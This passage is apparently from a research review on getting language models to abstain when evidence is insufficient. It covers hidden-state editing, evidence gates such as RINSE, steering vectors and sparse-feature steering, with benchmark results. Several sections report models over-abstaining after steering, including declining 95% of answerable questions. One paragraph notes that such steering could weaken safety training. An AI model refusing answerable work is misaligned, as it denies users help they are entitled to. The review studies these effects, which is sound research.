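To improve answers, they trained a small network that changes the hidden state r at three middle layers:

r′ = r + a‖r‖u(r)

Here u(r) is a unit vector that gives the direction of the change, and a sets the size of the change. The network computes both from r, and the language model's weights stay fixed. On αNLI, a test in which the model picks the likelier of two explanations for a pair of observations, the edits raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 50.8% to 72.5%.

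The detector for missing information scores the hidden state along a difference-in-means direction. The edits shifted that hidden state, and the direction's AUROC on the 1.5B model fell from 0.962 to 0.913. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, it fell from 0.919 to 0.836. Running the model twice, once with the edits to answer and once without them to score, avoids these drops but doubles the compute.

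Their solution is a second small network, M, that undoes the edits before scoring. They ran the same prompts with and without the edits and trained M to minimize

‖M(h_edited) − h_original‖²

The score is then the projection of M(h_edited) onto the unchanged direction. M starts as the identity function and learns only the correction. It is trained without answerability labels, so it can't learn one dataset's cues for unanswerability from them. On HellaSwag, M raised the AUROC to 0.888, recovering 63% of the loss.

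To test the whole system, Luo and colleagues made four versions of each αNLI item. One is complete, two each lack one observation but still count as answerable, and one has both observations replaced by unrelated text, so the correct response is to abstain. The table shows three-way accuracy, the share of items on which the system chose correctly among the two explanations and abstention.

| System | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
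|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.628 |
| Edits only | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.668 |
| Direction only | 0.560 | 0.743 | 0.828 |
| Both in one pass, edits not undone | 0.698 | 0.760 | 0.880 |
| Both in one pass, edits undone | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.858 |
| Both in two passes | 0.753 | 0.790 | 0.863 |

On the 1.5B model, accuracy doubles from 0.375 to 0.753, but the starting point is very low because the model initially never abstains, which caps its accuracy at 0.75, and always picks the same option, which halves that to 0.375. Most of the gain comes from combining the edits with the direction. Undoing the edits adds the last 0.055 on this model but lowers accuracy by 0.022 on the 7B model.

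The test also favors the gate. Luo and colleagues set the threshold to reject the lowest-scoring quarter of the items, and exactly a quarter should be rejected. Unrelated text is also easy to spot. A direction can detect it by layer 11, which they consider too early for a real judgment of whether the information is sufficient.

They therefore repeated the test on four datasets of questions with passages, where the model wrote its own answers. With the edits undone, the 7B system scored 0.849 on RepLiQA, up from 0.622 for the unmodified model, and 0.721 on the curated version of MuSiQue, up from 0.625. It gained only 0.009 on SQuAD 2.0, where the unmodified model already scored 0.826. On the full version of MuSiQue it lost 0.004 and scored 0.504, about what a system would get by always abstaining. The edits create part of the problem that the gate solves. Luo and colleagues trained the editing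 network only on answerable questions, which largely stopped the models from abstaining on their own.

### Checking the evidence before generating

In a retrieval system, which searches for passages and then generates an answer from them, a check on the evidence can run before the main model starts. Chen and colleagues built such a check, called RINSE, by adding up three scores:

1. how well the passages cover each part of the question;
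2. whether a small reading model finds a span of text it prefers to "no answer";
3. where the hidden state of a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model lies along a direction from insufficient to sufficient evidence.

The hidden state comes from the small model, so the check also works in front of a model available only through an API. The check takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds, less time than any of the 12 models Chen and colleagues tested needed to generate a short answer.

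Averaged over six datasets, RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for asking GPT-6 Luna directly. The hidden-state score alone averaged 74.4%. Removing it from RINSE lowered the system's average to 81.7%, so most of the accuracy is available without reading hidden states. On SQuAD 2.0, however, the hidden-state score alone was more accurate than the full system, at 71.2% compared with 68.4%.

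RINSE worked less well as a gate than its ranking suggests. Adding the gate to 12 models already instructed to abstain cut their average rate of answering on insufficient evidence from 63.6% to 51.1%, but also cut their rate of answering on sufficient evidence from 86.1% to 78.3%. If blocking a useful answer is as bad as letting through an unsupported one, the gate helps only when more than about 38% of queries lack sufficient evidence. The gate also cut generation time by 13.3%.

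A false alarm does less harm if the system responds by searching again instead of refusing to answer. *S2G-RAG* (2026) does this with a trained judge that doesn't read hidden states. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the judge had a false-positive rate of 6.44% (insufficient evidence judged sufficient), but it called 31.60% of sufficient evidence insufficient. In a search loop, the second kind of error mainly causes extra searching, whereas a system that used the judge to decide when to refuse would reject many questions it had enough evidence to answer.

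Prompting can work very well when the answer is plainly absent. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters passages that ranked highly in a search but lacked the answer. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions, far below the rates Chen and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Setiawan required a fixed reply format with a field for "answer" or "abstain", so the model had to decide explicitly.

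The same instruction failed when Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer. The models then answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A gate that checks whether the passages contain an answer would probably fail here too, because they do contain one. Comparing each answer with the model's answer without passages cut the rate to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers.

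### The side effects of steering

Steering needs no threshold, but its strength similarly affects how often a model abstains. At full strength, Lavi and colleagues' vector made models decline 95% of answerable questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports the same problem in Qwen3-4B, where adding a direction for ambiguous questions or for invented names also made the model decline clear questions about real things.

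In the best cases, steering changes the reasoning as well as the reply. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model named a senator and the year 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, the model replied that there had been several pieces of legislation and asked which one the user meant.

Steering along the direction for one kind of abstention can also affect other kinds. Without steering, Qwen3-4B did not recognize an invented film character it was asked about. When researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it answered the same question by naming an actress who does not exist. Subtracting the direction for invented names also changed how the model handled harmful requests, so steering meant to reduce needless abstention could weaken a model's safety training.

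A model that abstains on more unanswerable questions may have become more reluctant to answer any question. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), a study of stereotyped answers, a steering vector changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of questions whose context left the answer open, but also on 20.8% of questions whose context gave the answer. On questions about religion whose context gave the answer, accuracy fell from 0.484 to 0.084. Without steering, an instruction to abstain also raised the share of "unknown" answers, from 2.1% to 23.4% on questions about age.

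### Do the best reading directions also steer best?

A direction that detects unanswerable questions well may be a poor one to steer with. To test this for other concepts, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a continuous family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Here d is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w(λ) points along d. As λ shrinks, w(λ) gives less weight to directions in which questions of the same class vary a lot.

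A two-number example shows why the best λ for reading can differ from the best λ for steering. Suppose the class averages differ by d = (3, 1), and that within each class the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. With λ = 0, the formula gives the direction (1, 3), which relies mostly on the less noisy second number. If the scores are normally distributed, this direction has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for d. But adding (1, 3) to a hidden state mostly changes the second number, while the classes differ mostly in the first. If only movement along d changes the model's behavior, adding (1, 3) has 60% of the effect of adding d, which has the same length.

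The researchers tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on truthfulness and on positive versus negative sentiment. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best directions for detecting these properties had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means, d. The best directions for steering were always closer to d. For truthfulness, the best detection direction had only 21% to 64% of d's steering effect. This supports using d for steering, even where a trained probe detects better.

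The gap was smaller for the concept closest to unanswerability. For PopQA's factual questions, the researchers defined an "unknown" question as one the model never answered correctly in six attempts. The reading direction induced about as much abstention as d in Qwen and Gemma, and less in Llama. The model already abstained on most questions labeled "unknown", so this direction may largely represent that the model is about to abstain.

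The prompt allowed the reply "I don't know", and the three models already abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions without steering. Steering turned some of the uncertain errors into abstentions as well, but it also lost 1% to 7% of the correct answers.

When the researchers steered only the questions that the probe flagged, Llama's loss of correct answers fell from 7% to 2%, but Llama kept only 65% of the added abstentions on uncertain errors. Steering every question more weakly would also reduce the loss, so they compared the two approaches at an equal loss of correct answers. Steering only the flagged questions added more abstentions on uncertain errors in all three models. The increase was 29 points compared with 25 in Llama, 25 compared with 12 in Qwen, and 17 compared with 15 in Gemma.

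### Steering with sparse features

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, combined steering and gating in LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They used a sparse autoencoder to find three features that were active when the model correctly abstained and three that were active when it correctly answered. At each chosen layer, their method adds the directions of the abstention features and subtracts those of the answering features. It steers more strongly when the abstention features are already active, so that it affects answerable questions less.

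They also ran a text-only test on Qwen3.5-2B, using features found on SUM's maths problems. The table compares steering against an instruction to abstain and against the best of six methods that reject answers when the model seems uncertain. The scores for UNK-VQA and maths are harmonic means of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. The other three rows give the share of matched pairs in which the model answered the solvable version correctly and abstained on the unsolvable one.

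| Test | Unaided | Told to abstain | Best uncertainty method | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA, altered image questions | 35.2 | 11.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| Correct option missing | 24.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 30.2 |
| Options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.5 |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Maths, text only | 71.1 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 |

Steering scored highest on three of the five tests, beating the next-best method in the table by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improved on the instruction across all three sets of matched pairs, but on their main measure it did so for only one set. The sparse features added little on UNK-VQA, where steering with an ordinary vector scored 38.2.

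The instruction's results vary far more. On UNK-VQA, it made LLaVA abstain on 93.8% of unanswerable questions, but the model correctly answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones. Adding steering to the instruction lowered that accuracy to 4.0%. When the answer options didn't fit the question, though, combining the two reached 55.5, the best result on that test.
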